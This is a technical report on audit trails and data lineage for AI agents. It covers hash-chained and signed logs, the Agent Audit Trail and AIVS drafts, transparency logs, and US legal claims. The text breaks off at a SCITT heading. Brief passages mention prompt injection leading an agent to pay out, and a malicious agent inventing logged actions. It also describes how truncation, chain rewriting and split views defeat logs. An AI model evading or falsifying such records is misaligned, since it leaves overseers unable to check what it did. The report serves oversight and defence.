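# Audit trails and verifiable data lineage for AI agents: what they involve and what US security frameworks and laws ask for

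## What a record of an AI agent's actions has to show

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of an agent's actions, kept so that someone else can later reconstruct them. Data lineage is a record of where data came from, what happened to it and what was produced from it.

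Many fields used activity logs before anyone applied them to AI agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early argument for logging agents' activity, pointed out that logs let an investigator tie an agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices. Companies that sell security and compliance products now tell customers that US frameworks and state laws already call for such records.

### How a run proceeds

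A run starts with an instruction from a person or another program. The software around the model, often called the harness, passes the instruction to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with text. If that text names a tool and gives arguments for it, the harness calls the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it.

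A model affects the world only through tools, so the tool call is the natural place to make a record. An agent action is any step that has an effect or reads data, such as a tool call, file write, database query or payment. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also counts approvals and delegation requests, and argues that harm lies in a sequence of actions rather than in any single one. For example, a refund is harmless or fraudulent depending on what the agent read before paying it.

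Take a customer-service agent at an online shop. A support manager has authorised it to settle complaints and to refund up to $200 without asking. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads the email, queries the customer database for the order, issues a $180 refund and sends a reply. An ordinary application log of that run might look like this:

```
09:14:02  mail      read message     ok
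09:14:05  database  POST /query      200
09:14:09  payments  POST /refunds    200   amount=180.00
09:14:12  mail      send message     ok
```

All four lines are accurate, but they would look the same if the agent had pulled up another customer's order, or if the email had contained hidden instructions for the agent to pay (an attack called prompt injection).

### What the ordinary log misses

The log does not show whose authority the agent used. The payment service received the credentials of the shop's support system, which every agent in the department may share. The customer who asked for the money could not authorise the payment, and the manager who could was not there. The agent acted by delegation, meaning that it used authority granted by a person, an organisation or another agent, but the log does not record the grant. Kiteworks' *Tamper-Evident Audit Trails for AI Agents*, a vendor's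 account of the problem, says that the logs produced by software that runs agents have the same gap, because they identify a workflow and a type of agent but not the individual agent or the person behind it.

Responsibility for an action is harder to trace when several agents are involved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which one agent delegates a file deletion to another, leaving it unclear who is responsible. It recommends logging the caller's identity, the task, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome at every handover, along with an identifier that links each task to the one that started it.

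A reader also can't find out which data shaped the decision, because the second line shows a database query without its search terms or the row that came back. *Auditable Agents* (2026) uses a nearly identical case to distinguish two measures. Action Coverage Rate is about whether the relevant actions appear in the record, and Record Fidelity is about whether each recorded action keeps enough fields to reconstruct it. The shop's log has perfect coverage but poor fidelity.

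Other logs on the same machines do not supply the missing information. Operating-system audit tools record low-level requests from programs to the system, but *Right to History* (2026) notes that they cannot connect those requests to what the agent was doing. Logs of the model's inputs and outputs come closer. However, in a medical summarising task described by Kiteworks, such a log might omit which 23 patient records the agent had retrieved, even if it included the prompt template and the finished summary.

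The last gap is that the log can be altered. In an ordinary database, an administrator can change 180.00 to 80.00, or delete the line, and leave no sign. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could do this, but it does not help anyone detect a change or deletion.

Hashes and digital signatures are the two basic cryptographic tools for this. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes, so the altered refund line would no longer match its old hash. But whoever rewrites the line can also compute a new hash, so the old one is useful only if it is stored where they cannot reach it. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from the data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data, though the holder can still sign something false. *Agent Audit Trail*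 (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format, links each record to the hash of the one before and also allows signatures.

### Six tests for a record

The gaps in the refund log, and the uses people have for such a log afterwards, yield six tests.

The first is completeness, which means that the record contains every agent action in enough detail to reconstruct it. It should include refused attempts, since a run of refusals may be the only trace of an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces, which are the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. A reasoning trace is good evidence of what the model wrote but weaker evidence of what caused its action. *NIST CSF 2.0 and Agentic AI* (Smith, 2026), written for the access-control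 vendor Teleport, therefore overstates the value of decision trails when it says that they show why something happened, while ordinary logs show what happened.

Integrity, the second test, is whether a reader can detect a later change. A record that passes is tamper-evident, but changes to it may still be possible. A record can also pass this test and still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about its own agent. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. If the harness never records the refund, the remaining entries still match their hashes and their signatures still verify.

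Such logs can therefore disprove a claim that an agent stayed within its limits more easily than they can prove it. Suppose the shop says its agent never exceeded the $200 limit. An authenticated entry for a $250 refund, together with a complete list of the permissions the shop had granted, would disprove this. Intact entries below $200 cannot confirm it, however many there are, unless an independent record, perhaps the payment provider's own statement, would have shown any larger refund missing from the log.

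The third test is attribution. The record must identify both the particular agent that acted and the person or organisation whose authority it used, because either one alone can mislead. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting, observes that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user. An investigator who knows only which agent acted might then look for a software fault that does not exist.

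The fourth test is data lineage. For the refund, this means linking the $180 back to the email and the order row, and linking those sources to whatever the agent did with them, including any personal details it copied into the reply. A time-ordered log does not provide these links by itself. Bernstein's *Artifact lineage trail*, a page of documentation for agent software, explains that an audit log records that an agent wrote a file at a certain time, whereas lineage connects the file to the prompt, the inputs and the model that produced it. Someone who finds a mistake in the output can use lineage to work backwards from it.

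The fifth requirement is retention, meaning that the record still exists when someone needs it. *Visibility into AI Agents* cites a Google "nologging" provision under which logs last 72 hours, and a customer's complaint about a refund could easily arrive later than that. Keeping everything forever would create a privacy risk, because the shop's record would hold names, addresses and private correspondence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests longer storage where incidents are more likely or would be more severe. It also suggests using redacted logs for routine incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones when a case merits it.

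The sixth test is whether the record is verifiable, meaning that an outsider who does not trust its keeper can check it. For the shop, that outsider might be the customer's bank or a state attorney general. This test demands more than integrity. Bernstein's basic lineage record, for example, relies on an HMAC, a kind of hash that requires a secret key. A company can use it to check its own files, but an outsider would need the same key, and anyone who holds the key could also have forged the record.

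### Who says the law calls for such records

The claim examined here is that three American texts call for verifiable audit trails and data lineage for AI agents. The first is the Cyber AI Profile, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies its existing cybersecurity framework to AI. The other two are the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) and SB 53, a California law on the developers of the most advanced models. The full claim is recent, since NIST published the profile only in December 2025, as a preliminary draft, and people usually make only part of it at a time.

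Kiteworks' *The State AI Regulation Patchwork Is Coming for Your Technology Investments* makes the broadest claim. It lists the Texas and California laws, among others, and argues that every state AI regulation is ultimately about proving where sensitive data is, who can reach it and what AI does with it. Kiteworks sells a product that logs data access and tracks lineage. Containment AI's *The US State AI Law Patchwork* (2026) is more specific about SB 53 and tells businesses that use other companies' AI tools that "you need audit trails showing how those tools are being used". Containment AI sells software that sits between employees and AI models and logs every interaction.

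*What the NIST Cyber AI Profile Draft Tells Us About the Future*, from the digital identity company Keyfactor, reports that the draft emphasises traceable identities, defined permissions and continuous logging for agents. It also notes that the draft is early and may change.

The more careful statements include a qualification that the sales pages tend to drop. One of the earliest is a law firm's alert, Goodwin's *With TRAIGA, Lone Star State Leans Into AI Governance Regulation*, dated 9 July 2025, seventeen days after the governor signed the Texas act. Goodwin concedes that the law "does not impose governance requirements through the front door". It argues that a sensible business will still prepare information about its AI systems in advance, because the attorney general may demand specified details after a complaint. Goodwin concludes that the act in effect introduces recordkeeping.

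EverWorker, which sells software agents with built-in structured logs, is probably the most careful vendor on SB 53. Its *SB 53 AI Compliance* accepts that the legal duty may fall on the companies that create models, but predicts that "the operational burden will shift to model users" as customers and procurement departments come to expect the same standards. It even classes a system that issues refunds as high risk. The predicted shift would come from the market, and could happen without changing anyone's legal obligations.

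### Three senses of "require"

When these writers say that a law or framework "requires" or "needs" a record, they mean quite different things. PointGuard AI, another vendor, tells companies in *Multiple US AI Laws Effective in 2026* that documentation becomes mandatory in Texas. Driscoll (2026) writes in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* that TRAIGA "doesn't mandate recordkeeping", but advises lawyers to have their clients start a paper trail at once. Either could lead a company to buy the same logging product, but for different legal reasons.

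An express duty is a record-keeping obligation stated in the text of a law or framework. Kiteworks cites a federal example from outside AI law, the health-privacy rule under HIPAA, which requires mechanisms to record and examine activity on systems that hold patient data. Kiteworks also cites this provision as a reason for tamper-evident timestamps, but a duty to record and examine activity does not obviously require them.

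A record is a practical need if no law or framework requires it but a company could hardly meet a stated duty without it. Deloitte's *Turn AI compliance automation into downstream value* argues that SB 53 and a similar New York law create such a need. Developers must report certain safety incidents by a deadline, so Deloitte argues that they need continuous monitoring to notice the incidents in time. Deloitte sells compliance work, but its inference may still be sound. How much record-keeping it justifies depends on the duty, and noticing an incident may require far less than a signed record of every tool call.

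A record has an evidentiary benefit when no duty requires it but it helps its keeper prove a defence or answer an investigator. GLACIS's page *Texas TRAIGA (HB 149)* promotes this benefit by listing defences available under the act and offering "cryptographic receipts" for AI decisions as proof to support them.

If the shop handles the $180 refund correctly but keeps no adequate record of it, the consequences depend on why the record is needed. If the shop has an express duty to keep one, it is already in breach. If the record is a practical need, the breach comes later, when the shop misses a reporting deadline because nobody can work out what the agent did. If the record is useful only as evidence, the shop has broken no rule, but it may have trouble proving that the refund was proper.

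## A hash-chained log: the Agent Audit Trail draft

A hash chain is a sequence of records in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. If someone changes a record, the hash stored in the next record no longer matches it. Agent Audit Trail, the draft logging format mentioned above, uses a hash chain for AI agent logs and is detailed enough to apply to the example of the shop's refund.

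Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI wrote the format as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif designed it largely around Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. The IETF has not adopted the draft. Its header gives the standards track as its goal, but the IETF's tracker listed the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission with no publication stream or intended status. Version 01, dated 19 August 2026, appears to be the latest and expires on 19 February 2027. Other individual drafts cover similar topics, including Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026).

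### What a record contains

Each record is a JSON object, which is structured text made up of named fields and their values. Twelve fields are mandatory:

| Field | Contents | In the refund's record |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id`, `timestamp` | A unique identifier and the time of the event | 09:14:09 |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | The individual agent and its software version | The shop's support agent |
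| `session_id` | The run to which the record belongs | The same for all steps of the refund |
| `action_type` | One of seven types | `tool_call` |
| `action_detail` | Further fields that depend on the type | The payment tool's name and a hash of its parameters |
| `outcome` | `success`, `failure`, `timeout`, `denied` or `escalated` | `success` |
| `trust_level` | L0 to L4 | Depends on how the agent proves its identity |
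| `record_phase` | Whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action | `post_execution` |
| `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | The identifier and the hash of the previous record | Those of the database query |

The seven action types are `tool_call`, `tool_response`, `decision`, `delegation`, `escalation` (handing a matter to a human or a higher-authority system), `error` and `lifecycle` (starts, stops and configuration changes). The log can record refused attempts with the outcome `denied` and optional codes for the reason.

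The trust level runs from L0, for an agent with no cryptographic identity, to L4, for an agent and a counterpart that have verified each other and keep checking that both identities are still valid. The scale comes from another draft by Sharif. A reader cannot confirm the level from the record alone.

Sharif added `record_phase` in version 01 because a log written afterwards cannot show that anything checked the action before it ran. A refusal must now be labelled `pre_execution`, and in systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, every payment needs one record beforehand and another afterwards. But whoever writes the record also chooses the label, so the label doesn't prove when the record was written. In the draft's worked example, a record labelled as written before a sanctions check already states that the check took 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known at that point.

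The format handles attribution better than the shop's original log because every record names an individual agent. However, it has no mandatory field for the person or organisation whose authority the agent used. An optional field can identify a human who overrides the agent, but the support manager who set the $200 limit never did so, and an investigator could not identify that manager from the refund's record.

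### Changing the refund

The same JSON data can take many forms. The order of the fields can vary, and 180, 180.0 and 1.8e2 are the same number, yet each version would produce a different hash. The software therefore first converts the record to a canonical form, with a fixed field order and number format, according to a specification called RFC 8785 (abbreviated JCS). It then applies SHA-256, a widely used hash function. In the draft's formula, N is the record's position in the session:

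```
prev_hash(N) = hex( SHA-256( JCS( record(N-1) ) ) )
```

The "hex" step writes the result as 64 letters and digits. The hash covers every field of the previous record, including that record's own `prev_hash`, so each record indirectly covers all the earlier ones.

Here are the four steps of the refund as records 1 to 4. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters, and the listing omits most fields and the tools' responses. Record 0 opens the session and has the hash 3f9a.

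```
record 1  read email       parameters 71ac                prev_hash 3f9a
record 2  query database   parameters 0be4                prev_hash c27e
record 3  issue refund     parameters d815   amount 180   prev_hash 58b1
record 4  send reply       parameters 4c60                prev_hash e90d
```

The draft stores a tool's parameters only as a hash. The amount is readable here because the software also wrote it into an optional cost field, as in Sharif's example of a £500 transfer.

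Suppose someone opens the database and changes 180 to 1800 in record 3. A verifier recomputes the hash of each record and compares it with the value stored in the next one:

```
record 0 hashes to 3f9a   record 1 has 3f9a   match
record 1 hashes to c27e   record 2 has c27e   match
record 2 hashes to 58b1   record 3 has 58b1   match
record 3 hashes to 1b77   record 4 has e90d   MISMATCH
```

Under the draft's rules, the verifier reports a break at record 4, although record 3 was the one altered. The verifier cannot recover the original amount from the hash. If the shop keeps the full parameters in a separate system and someone changes the amount there, the chain still verifies. Detecting that change requires hashing the stored parameters again and comparing the result with d815.

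The comparison requires a next record, so a plain hash chain can't detect a change to the final entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log, and the chain caught them at nine, missing only the final entry. The 90% detection rate reflects the choice of positions, since only one entry in the whole log was exposed in this way.

### What the chain does not catch

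If someone deletes records 3 and 4, records 0 to 2 still form a valid chain, but the refund no longer appears in the log. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. They note that it suits an intruder, who wants to remove the most recent entries.

Sharif's answer is a closing record that contains the number of records and a session hash, computed over all the `prev_hash` values in order. However, the draft only recommends a closing record, and its seven mandatory verification steps don't include checking for one. A session without one counts as "orphaned", and monitoring software is then supposed to add a synthetic closing record. Crashes also leave sessions orphaned, so a truncated session looks like one that ended in a crash.

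Deleting an entire session can leave even less trace. Each session starts a new chain with an empty `prev_hash`, so no hash links one customer's refund to the next customer's. Every remaining chain still verifies unless another session's records mention the missing one, for example because an agent delegated work to it.

An operator can also rewrite the chain. Suppose the agent refunded $1,800, and the shop wants the log to show $180. The shop changes record 3, computes its new hash, puts that hash into record 4, and repeats the process to the end of the session. SHA-256 uses no secret, so a program can do this in a fraction of a second, and the resulting chain is valid. As with a single hash, only a copy that the shop can't alter would expose the rewrite. The draft recommends storing session hashes in a separate append-only system, which helps only if someone other than the shop controls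 that system.

The chain also cannot reveal an action that the software never logged. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. These gaps came from the harness itself, whereas the errors in the experiment with 28 falsified records described earlier were injected deliberately. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. It also dropped some calls whose arguments it rejected. Together these faults affected 19 of 28 runs with one model.

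The refused calls never ran, so these records omitted attempts rather than completed actions. Most harnesses did better. Dai and colleagues judged 33 of 365 unaltered records misleading, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The researchers noticed the gaps only because their test environment kept its own log of the traffic between the harness and the model.

### What signatures and changing keys add

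The draft allows each record to include a digital signature using ECDSA, a standard signature method. The software signs the canonical record without its signature field and then adds the signature. The next record's `prev_hash` covers the complete record, including the signature.

Signatures stop an intruder who can edit the log and recompute every hash but lacks the private key needed to sign the altered refund. They do not stop the shop if it holds the key, because it can sign the rewritten records too. They also don't stop truncation, because the remaining records keep their valid signatures. However, an intruder without the key could not sign a false closing record.

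For agents at level L2 and above, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the records and sign them with its own key. This protects the log from a misbehaving agent, but not from the shop if the shop controls the gateway. Sharif also recommends in an appendix that someone other than the agent's operator run the append-only copy of the log, and suggests a compliance team or an outside auditor, of which the customer's bank would have good reason to prefer the auditor.

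An intruder who steals the signing key can forge old records as well as new ones. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, published a way to prevent this. The logging machine changes its key after every entry and destroys the old one. It begins with a secret key, A(0), that a trusted second machine also has. For entry j it does the following:

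```
Y(j)   = hash( Y(j-1), encrypted entry j, type of entry j )
Z(j)   = MAC( A(j), Y(j) )
A(j+1) = hash( "Increment Hash", A(j) )
```

Y is the hash chain. Z is a message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the key can compute. The last line produces the next key, and the machine then deletes A(j). An intruder who breaks in after record 4 of the refund finds A(5), but cannot recover A(3) from it because a hash cannot be run backwards. The intruder therefore cannot make a valid tag for a changed refund. This protection of earlier records is called forward security. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can compute every later key and check every tag.

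Schneier and Kelsey wrote that no scheme can protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. They also noted that cryptography can detect a deletion but cannot prevent one. Prevention requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disk or a printer.

Ma and Tsudik added two objections. First, the scheme does not stop truncation of entries still on the logging machine, because the trusted machine does not know how many there should be. Second, a reader who checks a log before the trusted machine has received all of it can accept a forgery, because the reader sends that machine only the last chain value and its tag. An intruder with the current key can alter older entries, recompute the chain and make a valid final tag. The trusted machine detects the forgery only later, when it tests the older entries' own tags.

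Their remedy combines each new signature with a single running signature and erases the individual ones. An intruder then finds one signature for the whole log and cannot derive a valid signature for a shorter log from it. *waxseal*, an open-source Python library for agent logs, uses changing keys as Schneier and Kelsey do, but has a simpler defence against truncation. Its key advances with each entry and cannot be returned to an earlier state, so a shortened log no longer matches the key's position.

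This assumes that the machine destroys its old keys. An operator that kept a copy of A(0) could rewrite its log from the first entry. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a mailing-list message in which Kelsey wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Forward-secure keys therefore protect strongly against a later intruder but only weakly against a dishonest operator. They also cannot reveal an action that was never logged. *waxseal* counts failed writes separately for this reason, but it can only count events that other software passed to it.

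### AIVS and OpenTelemetry

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a format for handing a log to someone else. Despite its full name, Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, it is an individual Internet-Draft, like Agent Audit Trail. Version 00 dates from March 2026 and had an expiry date in September. The format packs a session into one compressed file that contains the hash-chained log, a summary, an optional signature over the whole session, the public key and a short Python program that checks the chain. The recipient needs no server or special software.

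This is convenient, but the hash in AIVS covers much less than the one in Agent Audit Trail. It covers the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost in cents, time and previous hash, but not the inputs or outputs. If the refund amount is in the inputs, someone can change it from $180 to $1,800 and every hash will still match. The change would show only if the software had also put the amount in the cost field, which could equally be meant for the price of running the tool. Stone nonetheless lists changes to any field as detectable.

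The written verification procedure also checks the signature against the session hash stored beside it without recomputing that hash from the log. Followed literally, it would accept a truncated or fully rewritten log with the original signature. A careful programmer would add the missing check. The recipient should also not rely on the enclosed program, because the party under examination supplied it and could supply one that always reports success. The draft acknowledges that the enclosed public key is self-asserted and that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain.

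Many agent systems instead produce telemetry, which is operational data for finding faults and measuring performance. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises such data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for what agents do, such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`. A span, which is a record of one operation, can include the agent's identifier and version, the model's name, the conversation and the number of tokens (units of text) the model processed.

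Software that follows the conventions records the system instructions and messages only if someone turns that on. Otherwise, the refund's spans might show the agent's call to the payment tool but not the email that led to it. The conventions also allow sampling, in which software keeps only some of the spans. Sampling is reasonable for measuring average speed, but it leaves gaps in an audit trail.

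OpenTelemetry spans are not tamper-evident. *Agent Flight Recorder* groups them with tools that assume a cooperative operator and a log that the operator can change, and Stone makes the same criticism. A company could add a hash chain to the spans it exports, but it would have to handle changing formats. The conventions still have "Development" status, and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. TrueFoundry, another vendor, notes that the conventions now have their own repository and are still evolving. *waxseal* describes a production system that began hashing more fields without marking the new version. Every older record then failed verification, although nobody had tampered with them.

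Agent frameworks do not fill this gap by themselves. Dai and colleagues had a language model search the source code of sixteen frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. It found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, and one of those added a checksum. A second model, from a different company, reached the same verdict on fifteen of the frameworks and gave the other partial credit.

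### Personal data and deletion

A hash chain adds to the privacy risk of a detailed log because it makes personal data hard to remove later. Sharif tries to keep such data out by banning raw inputs and outputs from the records and storing only their hashes. Companies that need the originals must keep them in a separate system with its own access controls. AIVS instead keeps the inputs readable and blanks out fields whose names contain words such as "password" or "key". This rule would miss personal data such as a customer's home address, and it would also blank out harmless fields such as "keywords".

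An attacker can work out a short input from its hash by guessing, although the Agent Audit Trail draft claims that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data. The claim is true of long, unpredictable data. But the agent can refund any amount from one cent to $200, which gives only 20,000 possibilities. If the parameters contain only the amount and an order number that the attacker already knows, the attacker can hash all 20,000 versions and find the one that matches the log. This takes a fifth of a second at the draft's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per hash. If the order number is an unknown six-digit number, the search takes a little over two days on one processor, and less on several.

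Anyone can identify two of the hashed values in the draft's worked example by trying short strings. One input hash begins 9f86d081, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". The parameters hash of the payment begins d4735e3a, as does the hash of the single character "2". Both values are presumably placeholders.

The usual remedy is a secret salt, a long random value that the software adds to the data before hashing. With a different salt for each record, an attacker would have to guess the salt as well as the amount, which is not feasible if the salt has 128 random bits. The shop keeps the salt with the original data and gives both to an auditor, who can then recompute the hash. The draft does not provide for a secret salt. Its optional nonce, also a random value, appears openly in the record and is not part of the parameters hash.

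Deletion is harder, because removing a record would break the chain. Suppose the customer asks the shop to erase their data, as people can under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Under the draft, the shop replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the old identifier, time and `prev_hash` but replaces the content with a reason for the deletion. The tombstone also stores the original record's hash. A verifier accepts the gap if this hash matches the `prev_hash` in the next record.

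The chain no longer protects that position, though, because the next record's hash covers the deleted record and not the tombstone. Anyone with write access can therefore change the tombstone's stated reason or date. They can also replace the record of an embarrassing refund with a tombstone and give the GDPR as the reason. Under the draft, the shop keeps the original signature, but it can't be verified because the signed content has been deleted. Having someone other than the shop sign the tombstone would fix much of this.

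The draft also recommends keeping a plain hash of the full content so that the shop can later show that the content existed. If the content was guessable, someone could recover it by testing guesses against the hash, which would undo the erasure. The hash is also of limited use as evidence, because checking it requires a copy of the content that someone else has kept.

Keeping personal data out of the chained record from the start works better. The chain then covers only a salted hash, while the content and the salt are stored elsewhere. When the shop deletes both, every link still verifies because no chained record has changed, and nobody can use the remaining hash to guess the content.

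*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a related method in which the recorder encrypts the content and later destroys the key. A key for each batch of events generates the keys for the individual events, so a deleted event key can be regenerated as long as the batch key exists. To erase the record of a single refund, the recorder must destroy the batch key, which also makes the other events in the batch unreadable unless they are first re-encrypted under new keys. The researchers do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR, since the remaining metadata might still identify someone.

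The shop must also decide how long to keep everything. Sharif recommends at least six months after a session closes, or twelve for high-risk systems. The hash chain doesn't help with retention, because it can verify correctly right up until the shop deletes it.

### What it costs

The best measurements come from *Agent Flight Recorder*, which timed each layer of its system separately on simulated agent runs of up to 10,000 events. Plain JSON logging took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. The full system, with hash chaining and outside commitments, took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. That is an increase of about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes over plain logging, although the paper presents the full system's totals as what it adds. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to sign a batch. The added time was even smaller when the researchers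 replayed 38 events from real coding agents.

*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained recording takes 93 times as long as a baseline with no integrity protection. The ratio is large because the baseline only adds an item to a list in memory, which takes almost no time. The system recorded about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, or roughly 22 microseconds per event. A model call or database query typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so neither system would noticeably slow down the refund.

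Signatures and outside timestamps take longer. Sharif reports about 2 milliseconds per signed record and 50 to 200 milliseconds for a timestamp from an outside authority, but doesn't describe the tests behind these figures. The draft therefore recommends requesting timestamps in batches. A record with optional fields takes up to 2,000 bytes, and an agent that writes 10,000 records a day would produce 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression.

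*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that a run with a thousand recorded steps, at 512 bytes each, produces about half a megabyte of records, so a large operator with a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily. These records contain identifiers, labels and hashes, and the emails, documents and query results they refer to need separate storage. The paper also finds that scanning content for problems takes far longer than logging it, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds for one scanner.

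Keeping a separate log to catch omissions also takes space. The outside log that Dai and colleagues used had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. In practice it was 2.78 times their size, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

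## Proof to outsiders: Certificate Transparency and SCITT

A company that holds both its log and the signing keys can rewrite the log unnoticed, so someone outside the company has to hold evidence of what the log originally contained. The same problem arose in web security in 2011.

### The web's version of the problem

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed file in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to that site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates. Laurie recounts in *Certificate Transparency* that an attacker used one for google.com to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Investigators counted at least 531 false certificates, but Laurie writes that the final number may never be known because DigiNotar did not have records of them all.

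Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs that anyone can inspect. The IETF published the protocol in 2013 as RFC 6962 and replaced it in 2021 with RFC 9162, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. A certificate authority submits each certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp, which browsers can require before they trust the certificate. Site owners check the logs for certificates they never ordered. In 2015 the logs revealed certificates that Symantec, a certificate authority, had issued for Google's domains without permission, and the investigation found thousands more, according to APNIC's *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017).

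The logs cannot stop an authority from issuing a false certificate or from leaving a certificate unlogged. They are nearly complete because Google's and Apple's browsers reject unlogged certificates. DigiCert reports that Google has required logging for all certificates since April 2018 and Apple since October 2018. AI agents have no equivalent, since a payment provider will carry out the shop's refund whether or not it is logged.

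### A tree of hashes

Certificate Transparency relies on a transparency log, an append-only log whose operator can prove that an entry is in it and that earlier entries have not changed. Both proofs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left.

Suppose the shop sends its agent's records to a transparency log run by another company. The log has eight entries. Entries 0 to 4 are the refund session from the previous section, with the refund itself at entry 3, and entries 5 to 7 belong to the next customer.

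```
                     root
                 /          \
             P                  Q
           /   \              /   \
         J       K          L       M
        / \     / \        / \     / \
       a   b   c   d      e   f   g   h
       |   |   |   |      |   |   |   |
entry  0   1   2   3      4   5   6   7
```

The operator hashes each entry to get a to h. It then hashes a and b together to get J, hashes J and K together to get P, and continues upwards:

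```
a    = hash( 00, entry 0 )
J    = hash( 01, a, b )
P    = hash( 01, J, K )
root = hash( 01, P, Q )
```

The 00 and 01 distinguish entries from pairs, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry. The root depends on every byte of all eight entries. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and the result is called a signed tree head.

Now the customer's bank wants to know whether the log contains the refund. The shop gives the bank the record, and the operator supplies its position and three hashes, c, J and Q. This is an inclusion proof. The bank fills in the missing hashes itself:

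```
d    = hash( 00, refund record )
K    = hash( 01, c, d )
P    = hash( 01, J, K )
root = hash( 01, P, Q )
```

If the result matches the signed root, the record is in the log. A record with a different amount would give a different d and therefore a different root. The bank does not need to see the other seven records.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A million is about 2^20 (1,048,576), so proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries, it takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. With a plain hash chain, the bank would need every record from the refund to the end of the log.

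A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log only added entries to an older one. Suppose the bank saved the tree head when the log had six entries. That tree had P on the left and L on the right, so the operator sends P, L and M, and the bank computes both roots:

```
old root = hash( 01, P, L )
new root = hash( 01, P, hash( 01, L, M ) )
```

If both match the signed roots, the first six entries are unchanged. An operator who had altered the refund in the meantime would need one value of P for the old root and another for the new one. Deleting entries from the end also fails, because the tree head the bank saved records six entries. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for a million entries contains at most 21 hashes.

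### Two versions of one log

An operator can still cheat by keeping two trees, which is called a split view. Suppose the agent refunded $1,800. The operator, colluding with the shop, shows the bank a tree with the true amount and shows the state attorney general another tree with $180. Each tree is internally consistent, so every proof verifies. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log could do this under their protocol, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

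If the bank and the attorney general compared tree heads, they would find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator. This would prove that the operator had signed two versions of the log. But the bank and the attorney general have no particular reason to compare tree heads, so transparency logs use witnesses to check them. A witness stores the last tree head it accepted from a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and, if it is valid, adds its own signature, called a cosignature. It will refuse to sign a tree head from the other version. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, describes how readers can check for a quorum of cosignatures before they trust an inclusion proof.

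A single honest witness can confirm that the log it sees is append-only, but it may never see a different version shown to others. According to a message on the Sigsum mailing list (2022), a cosignature means only that nobody has shown that witness a split view, so one may still exist.

The quorum size determines how many dishonest witnesses the system can tolerate. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, an operator needs six cosignatures to support two versions of the log. Five honest witnesses cannot supply them, because each signs only one version, but a single dishonest witness who signs both provides the sixth. With a quorum of four, the operator needs eight cosignatures and therefore three dishonest witnesses, but two offline witnesses can then delay the log.

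This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes fifteen ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated machines that trusted custodians look after. But Google's TrustFabric team operates the network and backs it with its own reputation, so the devices don't count as fifteen independent witnesses. The team also runs a staging witness in the cloud and is still preparing a production version, according to transparency.dev.

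Witnesses do not examine the entries. They would cosign a log full of invented refunds as readily as an accurate one.

### SCITT: the same idea for any signed statement

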